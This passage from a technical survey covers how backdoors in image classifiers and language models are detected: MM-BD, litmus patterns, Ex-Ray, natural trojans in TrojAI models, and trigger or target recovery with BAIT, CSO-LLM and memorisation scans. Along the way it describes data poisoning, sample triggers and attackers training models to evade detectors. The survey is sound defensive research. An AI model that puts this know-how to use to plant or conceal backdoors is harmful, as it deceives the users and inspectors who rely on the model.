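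The largest of ten margins will usually look somewhat large, so the inspector has to allow for having picked it. MM-BD fits a bell-like curve with a longer right tail (a gamma distribution) to the other classes' margins. Let q be the share of this curve that lies below the largest margin, and K the number of classes. The p-value is

p = 1 − q^(K−1)

MM-BD flags a model as backdoored if the p-value is below 0.05, and takes the class with the largest margin as the backdoor's target. With ten classes, q = 0.98 gives p = 0.17, which is too high to flag the model. If q is 0.999, p is 0.009 and MM-BD flags it.

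The table shows the share of backdoored models in which each method found the backdoor and identified the right target class. Each figure comes from 30 ResNet-18 models trained on small photographs in ten classes. "One class" means the trigger worked on only one source class, and "all" means it worked on every class except the target.

| Trigger | MM-BD, one class | MM-BD, all | Neural Cleanse, one class | Neural Cleanse, all |
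|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the picture | 87% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| One slightly altered pixel | 83% | 100% | 57% | 37% |
| Patch like those in *BadNets* | 90% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Single-colour patch | 77% | 100% | 90% | 77% |
| Blended noisy patch | 87% | 100% | 37% | 33% |

Neural Cleanse did well on some patch triggers, as its design would suggest, but MM-BD's results varied much less with the type of trigger. MM-BD also found most of the triggers that worked on a single class, and it took 27 seconds per model on average, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

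MM-BD wrongly flagged 13% of the 30 clean models trained on the same photographs, more than the 5% that its threshold should allow, though Neural Cleanse flagged 43%. With ten classes, only nine margins remain for estimating what is normal. On a dataset with 100 classes, MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean models. In the ten-class tests, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms but lowered the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

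Newer evaluations confirm part of this. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), MM-BD named the right target for 80.0% of backdoored models overall, close to K-Arm's 79.6% and far above Neural Cleanse's 35.1%. The paper's own detector reached 86.7% but needed clean pictures. MM-BD did much worse on German road signs, where it was right for between 0% and 50% of models, depending on the network design. In their own road-sign tests, Wang, Xiang and colleagues had found 73% to 100%, depending on the trigger. A user with a road-sign model can't know in advance which result applies.

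Like Neural Cleanse, MM-BD has no outlier to find if every class is the target of some trigger. In ten such models, the margins were still larger than those of clean models, but using this difference to detect backdoors required clean models for comparison. Even when MM-BD works, it identifies only the likely target class, not the trigger.

### Reading the scores of a few probe images

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, used a trained classifier to identify suspicious outputs. They first trained hundreds of clean and backdoored models for the same task, then passed a few images, the litmus patterns, through every model. A simple classifier used the raw scores to predict whether each model had a backdoor. Ten images and 43 classes of road sign, for example, give 430 scores per model.

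Training used the classifier's errors to improve both the classifier and the images, repeatedly adjusting the pixels so that clean and backdoored models would respond to them as differently as possible. To test a new model, the inspector only runs it on the finished images and gives its scores to the classifier.

| Models | AUC with 10 random-noise images | AUC with 10 litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|
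| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, VGG-like networks | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Road signs, ResNet-like networks | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Random noise worked fairly well on digits, so those backdoored models gave unusual scores even to meaningless images. On the other datasets, the method needed optimised images. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each optimised image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored model is likely to respond strongly to it. That would make the method a test of overconfidence, but the classifier can use any regularity in the scores, and the experiments don't show which one it uses.

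The triggers in the test models were new to the classifier but came from the same set of 20 small handmade patches. When the training patches were 7 by 7 pixels and the test patches 5 by 5, the AUC on road signs was 0.83. With the sizes swapped, it was 0.80. If a small change in patch size makes this much difference, a colour filter could be much harder to detect.

Testing a road-sign model takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly half an hour for the researchers' version of Neural Cleanse. However, like the ghost-neuron detector, the method depends on labelled practice models.

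### Confident models without a backdoor

*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) showed that clean image classifiers can label images with near certainty even when no person would recognise anything in them. An image that a model classifies as a castle with 99.99% confidence is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The search in MM-BD finds such images in clean models too, so only an unusual difference between classes counts as evidence.

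Even that difference can have an innocent cause. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean models with more pictures of trucks than of anything else. MM-BD raised no false alarm when the imbalance was moderate, but it did when the imbalance was severe. They also trained a clean model with an extra loss term that rewarded a large margin for one class. Its accuracy was normal, at 91.4%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of about one in 100 billion. Honest developers have no reason to train a model this way, but the result shows that a model can have a large margin without a trigger.

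Other clean models have a class that is easy to reach because its members share strong features. Among models that classify three-dimensional point clouds, MM-BD wrongly flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten backdoored ones. The researchers suggest that clean point-cloud models already contain patterns that push many inputs to one class. They consider ruling out these "intrinsic" backdoors an open problem.

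### Backdoors without overconfidence

A backdoor that the model has learned only weakly may not produce a large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this with attacks that left all training labels correct, which makes the trigger harder to learn.

| Attack success rate | Backdoored models found by MM-BD |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 94% | 10 of 10 |

Strong backdoors can also go undetected if the attacker trains the model to hide them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that MM-BD detected none of ten such models and a refined version detected four.

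Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor that works 11% of the time can be enough for an attacker who can try many times or whose target has many users. Weak backdoors also need fewer poisoned examples. To find out whether weak backdoors are harder to detect, one of TrojAI's test teams used language models that NIST had trained but left out of two competition rounds because their backdoors didn't work reliably enough.

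In the first round, the models answered questions about a text. The team measured success with the F1 score, which measures how closely the model's answer matches the one the attacker wanted, with 1 for a perfect match. Models had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs to enter the competition, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, which the report calls somewhat surprising.

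Four detectors had ranked the competition models perfectly, but in the second round their performance on models with weak backdoors varied widely, and in the worst case the AUC fell to roughly 0.5. A backdoor counted as weak if each of its triggers worked less than 95% of the time, so some may still have been fairly reliable.

Only 12 models met the conditions for the second test, so the size of that fall is uncertain. The study also measured how well detectors worked, not how confident the models were, so it doesn't establish whether weak backdoors in language models lack the overconfidence seen in strong ones. Triggered language models can produce less random output, much like the effect STRIP looks for in images, but an inspector would have fewer chances to see this if the trigger worked only occasionally.

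## Telling a planted backdoor from a learned shortcut

Clean models, in which nobody planted a backdoor, often fail the tests described so far. A search finds a small patch that changes most answers, or one class has an unusually large margin. Whether an inspector should report such a finding as a backdoor depends partly on how "backdoor" is defined.

### Four definitions

Three cases show where the definitions differ: the copyright tag on the horse pictures, the yellow sticker on the stop sign, and an adversarial patch, which someone designs after training to fool a clean model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found such a patch for an ordinary VGG16 classifier they had downloaded. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture and made the model give the same wrong answer on 93.8% of 50,000 photographs.

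| What makes something a backdoor | Copyright tag left in by accident | Sticker planted by an attacker | Patch that fools a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intended it | No | Yes | No |
| Someone tampered with the data or the model | No | Yes | No |
| It is the strongest feature in the training data | Possibly | Usually | No, because no training picture contains it |
| Someone could exploit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

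Defining a backdoor by intent is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, but intent can't be detected in the weights. If a saboteur had added the copyright tags to the horse pictures, training on them would have produced the same classifier. Definitions based on intent and on tampering give the same answer in all three cases, but they would differ for an attacker who notices the tags and deliberately leaves them in.

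If a backdoor is defined by tampering, someone with the training data can at least check for it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such a definition in *Securing Code Understanding* for models that read program code. They call a backdoor natural if the model learned it from biases in ordinary data, such as a variable name that happens to occur with one label. They distinguish this from an adversarial perturbation, which need not resemble anything in the data.

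Their examples show how hard the second distinction is to make. Renaming a variable to "filename" moved a snippet containing a password-like secret from sixth to second place in a search for code that reads credentials from a file. "Filename" occurs in 9,218 samples of the data they checked, so a learned association is plausible. In another example, a model stopped recognising a defect when they renamed a variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". "Token" occurs in two samples of the relevant data and "Choice" in none, so this name looks more like an adversarial perturbation.

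Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what an attacker could do with it. *BadNets* requires normal accuracy without the trigger and a wrong answer with it. Tao and colleagues also require that the same trigger work on most inputs and that a person still be able to see the original object. This definition covers all three cases, assuming that the copyright tag works on most pictures. It also covers natural backdoors, of which Tao and colleagues found 315 in 56 clean models from the internet, with at least one in every model. If every model has a backdoor in this sense, finding one is not evidence against the supplier.

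### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. They consider a defender who has the training set and wants to find the poisoned examples. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature like any other, something that a picture either contains or doesn't.
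2. Natural features can work as triggers. In ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball", although nobody has altered the data.
3. An attacker can plant a feature that might well have occurred naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures then leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat.
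4. Nobody has a formal description of natural images that would rule out a collection with many cats in hats.
5. A test that flags the hats in the poisoned collection would therefore also flag them in an innocent collection with the same pictures.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. In classical statistics, a defender may know that clean data follow a bell curve and can treat points far from it as suspicious. No such curve exists for photographs. People know that a stop sign is not a speed limit sign, which helps them catch crude poisoning that uses wrong labels, but that knowledge is itself an assumption about the data. It doesn't help with the cats, whose labels are correct.

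The argument shows that every detector relies on an assumption, which an attacker can try to break, but not that detection is hopeless. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small. Other defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, or that training on them doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples.

#### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the average margin of the labelled class on pictures with a certain feature, when exactly k other training pictures contain it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such picture:

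s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more training picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. A feature's strength is how much the margin rises when one more training picture contains it. A working backdoor must be strong at some point as triggered pictures are added. Suppose the margin of the attacker's label on triggered pictures is −3 when no training picture contains the trigger, and 5 when 400 do. The average gain is 8/400 = 0.02 per picture, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 somewhere between 0 and 400 pictures.

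This doesn't prove that no natural feature is stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence need not flag the weaker one. That is reasonable, but it changes the definition of a backdoor so that a natural feature can count as one and a weak planted trigger may not.

Their method looks for a group of training pictures that strongly support one another:

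1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each picture, estimate how much the presence of every other picture in the training set raises or lowers its margin.
3. Search for the group whose members raise one another's margins most, compared with what a random group of the same size would do. The number of poisoned pictures is unknown, so try several sizes, with 1,000 random starts for each.
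4. Score every picture by how often it ends up in such a group, remove the top 10% and train a new model on the rest.

They tested this on eight poisoned versions of a collection of small photographs, using a small network (ResNet-9). Without a defence, the models classified 10.7% to 75.6% of triggered pictures correctly. After the clean-up, this rose to 83.1% to 85.1%, less than one point below the accuracy on clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on triggered pictures in six of the eight tests but much worse in one (71.3% against 84.7%).

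The assumption failed in one test, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures. Half of the poisoned pictures were enough to teach the models the trigger completely, so adding more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Ranking pictures by their estimated support from the poisoned group separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.99. They could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender wouldn't know that. Knowing the amount of poison wouldn't be enough to choose the right training fraction either, since another test with 5% poisoned had an AUC of 0.98 when the models trained on half the data.

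The method would also remove a tenth of the pictures from a clean training set, because a clean set has a strongest feature too. A defender therefore can't use the method to tell whether an attack took place. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can't use it at all, because they have no training set to search.

### Ex-Ray

An inspector with only the model can make a narrower assumption about which features planted triggers use. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed. It assumes that a natural trigger works by adding or removing the features that distinguish the two classes involved, and that a planted trigger mostly uses other features.

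In one clean TrojAI model, two classes of invented traffic sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. The scanner's "trigger" was a patch that resembled the other sign's symbol, and drawing that symbol on a sign nearly turns it into the other sign.

Ex-Ray checks this by swapping activations, the values that neurons produce for a picture. Let V be the class that the trigger changes and T the class it produces. Let v and t be the activations of one late layer for a picture of each class. Ex-Ray searches for a mask M with a number from 0 (leave this neuron alone) to 1 (swap it completely) for each neuron, so that

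(1 − M) · v + M · t leads to the answer T, and

(1 − M) · t + M · v leads to the answer V.

Among the masks that do this, it looks for the one with the smallest sum. Both directions matter because a trigger can also work by suppressing the features of V, which a search in one direction may miss. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Find the mask M₁ that exchanges clean pictures of V with clean pictures of T.
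2. Find the mask M₂ that exchanges clean pictures of V with the same pictures after adding the reconstructed trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough, that is, if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

In an invented layer of five neurons, M₁ = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0), the overlap is 1.8 and the smaller mask sums to 2, so the ratio is 0.9 and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ = (0.2, 0, 0, 1, 0.8), the ratio is 0.1 and the trigger looks planted.

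The search for masks is partly random and may use only a few pictures, so two masks can differ even if they have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore also tests each mask in the other's place. If both swaps work more than 80% of the time, it classifies the trigger as natural. A model counts as clean if all its reconstructed triggers are natural.

Liu and colleagues mainly added Ex-Ray to ABS, the scanner that starts from single neurons. The table shows the results on TrojAI's practice models from 2020 and 2021, before and after adding Ex-Ray. The last column gives the accuracy of calling every model clean.

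| Models | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Calling all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% | 66.7% |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6% → 87.4% | 66.7% |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% | 66.7% |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8% → 81.2% | 66.7% |
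| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1% → 80.9% | 58.3% |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms but also discarded between 15% and 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. The starting accuracies are low partly because Liu and colleagues let ABS reconstruct large triggers, so that it would miss few backdoors and give Ex-Ray many candidates to filter. On TrojAI's withheld models, which are a better test, Ex-Ray raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

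Other scanners gained less. On round 2 models with polygon triggers, Neural Cleanse's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 73.2%. (The paper's text gives 44.7% and 70.8%, but its counts of models fit the higher figures.) A trigger-inversion method from SRI, one of the competing teams, rose from 53.6% to 68.5%, barely above the 66.7% accuracy of calling every model clean. A version of SRI's method with its own trained classifier rose from 85.8% to 88.2%.

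Ex-Ray's failures follow from its assumption. In one case, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed in having red or white borders, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. In another, a clean model had two nearly identical classes, and almost any small disturbance could change its answer. The reconstructed trigger resembled neither class, so Ex-Ray failed to reject the false alarm. An attacker can also make Ex-Ray unreliable by training a model to evade it, though this somewhat reduces the model's accuracy.

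### Natural trojans in TrojAI's clean models

Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL examined the clean models that TrojAI's detectors wrongly flagged. In the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues, they call the suspected flaws "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone manipulated the model deliberately.

They took each team's best detector and marked a clean model as a candidate if at most half of the teams had classified it correctly. Over the first twelve rounds, this gave 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

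The researchers compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size to find out what the candidates had in common. Candidates had often been trained more strongly against adversarial examples. In round 5, half of them came from one of the eleven available datasets, a set of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round. It is also unclear whether these models had real flaws or were just unlike the models used to develop the detectors.

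#### Patches on traffic signs

In a second experiment, the researchers searched directly for adversarial patches, using the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 (2022). They optimised patches of three sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and ran each search five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, like the polygons that TrojAI planted.

Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. When the patches were smallest and placed on the sign, only backdoored models had a group of patches with very high success rates. Many of these patches were the planted triggers. Among those that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the attacker's target, and most looked like the original polygon.

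When the researchers excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. They conclude that the remaining small patches never worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked nearly always. Their sentence stating the 80% limit is unclear, but no other reading fits the rest of their results. The content of the patch also mattered, as small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never worked more than 10% of the time.

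On these models, then, an attack success rate near 100% is good evidence of a planted trigger. The rule doesn't carry over to other models, since Tao and colleagues' patch reached 93.8% on a clean classifier. TrojAI had trained its round 11 models to resist adversarial examples, which may explain the difference. The experiment also provides little evidence about why detectors raise false alarms, because round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean models.

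#### Satellite pictures

The same researchers also proposed a way to find shortcuts without optimisation. In their example, a model classifies buildings from satellite pictures and has learned that schools tend to have football pitches. It sometimes mistakes a military base with a pitch for a school, so an army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base.

The method takes one class and one attribute of the pictures, such as the time of day, and compares the model's error rates. Let p be the error rate on n pictures with the attribute, p′ the error rate on n′ pictures without it, and p\* the error rate on both groups together. The score is

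z = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

A score far from zero means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers computed this score for a vision transformer that was adapted to a dataset of over a million satellite images and had 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for time of day, with the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 standing out, and −15.5 for location.

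The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, but values this large would remain significant after correcting for that. More importantly, z doesn't measure the size of the difference. With 1,000 pictures in each group, error rates of 20% and 40% give a score of about −9.8. With 10,000 in each, rates of 27% and 33% give about −9.3. The method also assumes that attributes such as time and place are independent of one another and of the class. If bases in one region look different and the satellite passes over that region at 8:30, that time could get an extreme score even if the hour itself has no effect on the model. The researchers left open whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

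#### Language models

The final report also has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but its experiments used only planted triggers, so they don't show how a natural trojan would look. The researchers measured attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier word when processing the next one. They compared a clean Gemma 2 model from 2024 with two backdoored versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". On five prompts for each trigger, the trigger word received more attention in the model with that backdoor than in the other two. They also tested a backdoored Llama 2 model from 2023 on one question, with and without its trigger. The trigger again received a lot of attention, but they had no clean version for comparison.

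Narrower text models provide better evidence. Tao and colleagues found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean sentiment classifier's output in 90% of cases. Chen and colleagues searched for natural triggers in six code models, all released before 2025. When the models were recognising defective code, the natural triggers worked between 2.8% and 73.8% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the label change, while planted triggers worked almost always. In StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, two larger models that summarised code, natural triggers worked 5.4% and 7.1% of the time on average.

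Chen and colleagues also looked at how one of the smaller models represented its inputs. In a backdoored version, inputs with the planted trigger formed a cluster apart from clean inputs in the deeper layers, while in a clean version, inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the rest. A defence that looks for a separate cluster would therefore tend to miss natural trojans.

### False alarm or real fault

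A natural trojan is a false alarm for someone checking whether a supplier can be trusted. Liu and colleagues describe a clean classifier that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos. A small patch with a junco's eye and beak made it misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures, and they expect any model that separates two such similar birds to have this kind of weakness. They compare a backdoor scanner to a virus scanner, which is of little use if it keeps flagging harmless files. A natural trojan still calls for some caution in using the model, but it isn't a reason to reject the model and its supplier, as a planted backdoor is.

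Finding a natural trojan is a correct result for someone who has to rely on the model's answers. An attacker can exploit the trojan, and it can also cause harm by accident, for instance when a programmer happens to name a variable "filename". Ex-Ray's verdict of "natural" concerns whether the supplier planted the trojan, and an inspector who then deletes the finding from the report withholds something the user needs.

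The distinction also matters for repairs. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored models to ignore their reconstructed triggers, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. For the planted backdoors, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. For the natural ones, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Tao and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The loss of accuracy probably depends on the shortcut. A horse classifier doesn't need copyright tags, but a bird classifier that ignores beaks will be worse at telling a junco from a hummingbird.

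## Recovering triggers from language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Trigger inversion for images relies on conditions that text doesn't meet. A pixel's brightness can change gradually, so a search can follow the gradient towards the trigger, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car". The inspector also doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. An image classifier has a short list of possible targets, but a language model's target can be any sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

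There are too many possible triggers and targets to try them all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion triggers of just three tokens. A seven-token target from Llama 2's smaller vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10³¹ sequences.

### Mixing tokens to get a slope

PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners that researchers at Purdue University published in 2022, get the slope back by letting the search mix tokens. A model turns each token v into a list of numbers, its embedding eᵥ. Instead of choosing one token for a position in the trigger, the search gives every token a score zᵥ and feeds the model a weighted average of embeddings:

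wᵥ = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

input = Σᵥ wᵥeᵥ

The search can now adjust the scores gradually to make the target more likely, but it may settle on a mixture of tokens that no user can type. To avoid this, DBS lowers the temperature τ during the search to concentrate the weight on one token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, but 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0% at τ = 0.2. PICCOLO mixes whole words instead of tokens and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the most weight.

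Trigger inversion worked well when there were few possible targets. Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for the Purdue team's trigger-inversion detectors in TrojAI's five text rounds between March 2021 and January 2022, but they don't say which method produced each result.

Recovering triggers from chatbots was much harder. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) adapted DBS and four similar methods to search for the trigger and the target together. The search first looked for a trigger that made the model begin its answer with the same token whatever the prompt. It fixed that token as the start of the target, then looked for a trigger that also produced a consistent second token, and so on. Each new token made the search harder, because the trigger still had to produce all the earlier ones. On one backdoored Llama 2 model, four methods ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real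 trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

### Strings that work but aren't the trigger

Knowing a backdoor's target text makes it much easier to find a string that produces that text, but not to find the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 competition in which each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Competitors received the target texts and had to find the triggers.

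*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one competitor's results on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. The best run used GCG, a gradient-guided search that swaps tokens, and found strings that produced the target 98.7% of the time. Their overlap with the planted triggers was only 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sentences scored about 0.14 because they shared short phrases with the triggers by chance.

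Some recovered strings may activate the backdoor even though they differ from the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers in backdoored models. Other strings may make the model produce the target text without using the backdoor, as they might with a clean model. An inspector can't tell these cases apart from a high success rate alone.

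Ordinary words cause another kind of false lead in classification tasks. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes a model towards "positive", as it should. Li and colleagues show how much such words hinder the search for triggers. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small model from 2022, to classify film reviews, and poisoned 0.5% of the negative training reviews with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which then worked every time.

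They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one moved negative reviews towards "positive". For a candidate z, the score was

M(z) = average of [p(negative) − p(positive)] over negative reviews with z added

A low score is suspicious. The top candidate was "Effective", with a score of 0.241, while "seriously" ranked 830th with 0.798. A search that built longer triggers from the best few hundred tokens would have dropped "seriously".

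*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposed a blacklist of words that naturally suggest the target, but it is difficult to decide which words to include. The backdoored model answered "positive" with at least 98% probability when given only the word "seriously", so a blacklist based on the model's own answers would probably have removed the trigger.

CSO-LLM uses a penalty instead. It looks at the change that a candidate causes in one of the model's inner layers, and measures how closely the direction of that change matches the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. If C(z) is this similarity, the new score is

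J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls to 2,354th place, while "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second. The assumption, which is close to Ex-Ray's, is that a planted trigger reaches the target without using the target's normal features.

In this example the penalty far outweighs the original score, so the result depends heavily on λ and on the choice of layer, which Li and colleagues select with a separate procedure. Their method also needs clean examples of every class and a model that answers with a single token from a fixed list. It doesn't cover a chatbot whose target could be any text.

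### Searching for the target instead

BAIT reconstructs the target sentence rather than the trigger. The poisoned training examples pair many different prompts with the same target sentence. The model learns from them to associate the trigger with the sentence, and also each word of the sentence with the next. An inspector can use the second association without knowing the trigger.

The scanner works as follows:

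1. Take 20 clean prompts and add the same token to all of them, as if the model had already begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the most likely token to all the prompts and repeat, up to 20 tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the sequence's Q-score.
5. Do the same for every starting token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

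For most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged probabilities are low. But if the starting token is the first token of the target, a backdoored model should keep producing the same sentence whether the prompt is about cooking or national parks.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for the probability Q(t) of the target's t-th token, given the tokens before it:

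Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

- ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned.
- α is the model's average probability of giving the whole target when the trigger is present.
- β is the same for the correct answers to clean training examples.
- m is the length of the answer in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

For a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the limit is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The limit is this high even with only 1% poisoned data because the second term in the denominator is about 0.0000013, far smaller than the first. The formula spreads the model's mistakes on ordinary text evenly over about 128,000 tokens, so it gives almost no probability to ordinary text that begins like the target and then continues differently.

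Real text isn't like that, especially after a common first word. One of their targets began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the averages over 20 prompts were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the scanner wrongly chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

When the model is moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one step ahead. It tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one with the most predictable successor. Here "have" was followed by "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best successor to "are" had only 0.17. If the entropy is very high, BAIT abandons that starting token, which saves time.

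#### How well BAIT works

The main test covered 122 open models, half of them backdoored, built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models from 2023 and 2024. BAIT's AUC was 0.98 on average, compared with 0.61 for the five adapted methods. At the 0.9 threshold, it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one. (Reese and colleagues count 125 models, which is these plus three closed OpenAI models. With later additions, the paper reaches 153.)

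The 0.61 figure is for methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to a task outside their original purpose. DBS did best among them, with 0.64. The figure therefore reflects how badly a joint search for trigger and target works, not how well DBS scanned classifiers.

Most of these models had a two-part trigger, with one part in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the other in the user's message, and the backdoor needed both. The split didn't matter to BAIT's results because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. BAIT also ranked all the backdoored models above the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 7B and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, whose vocabulary is eight times larger.

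BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so a customer can use it on a closed model if the supplier provides those probabilities. The researchers tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and it recovered two of the three targets exactly. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!", which is still odd enough to raise suspicion.

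BAIT depends on the target having a fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will produce the full target when given a clean prompt and the target's first token. Insecure code can do the same damage with different variable names and surrounding code, so one token may not lead reliably to the next. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train a model to evade it, although in Shen and colleagues' test this made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

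### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to recover triggers without knowing the target. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses its words.
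2. Group similar outputs and look in the largest group for strings that keep coming back. The method comes from biology, where it finds recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the pieces by their effect inside the model.
4. Test the ten best pieces on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

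The first step works because the attacker's training examples began with the same marks, followed by the trigger. In the backdoored models, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the original trigger, depending on the model and task.

The ranking in the third step combines three signs. With a trigger in place, the model gives it little attention when processing the words of the prompt. The next-token probabilities become less random. And the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates

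L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer]

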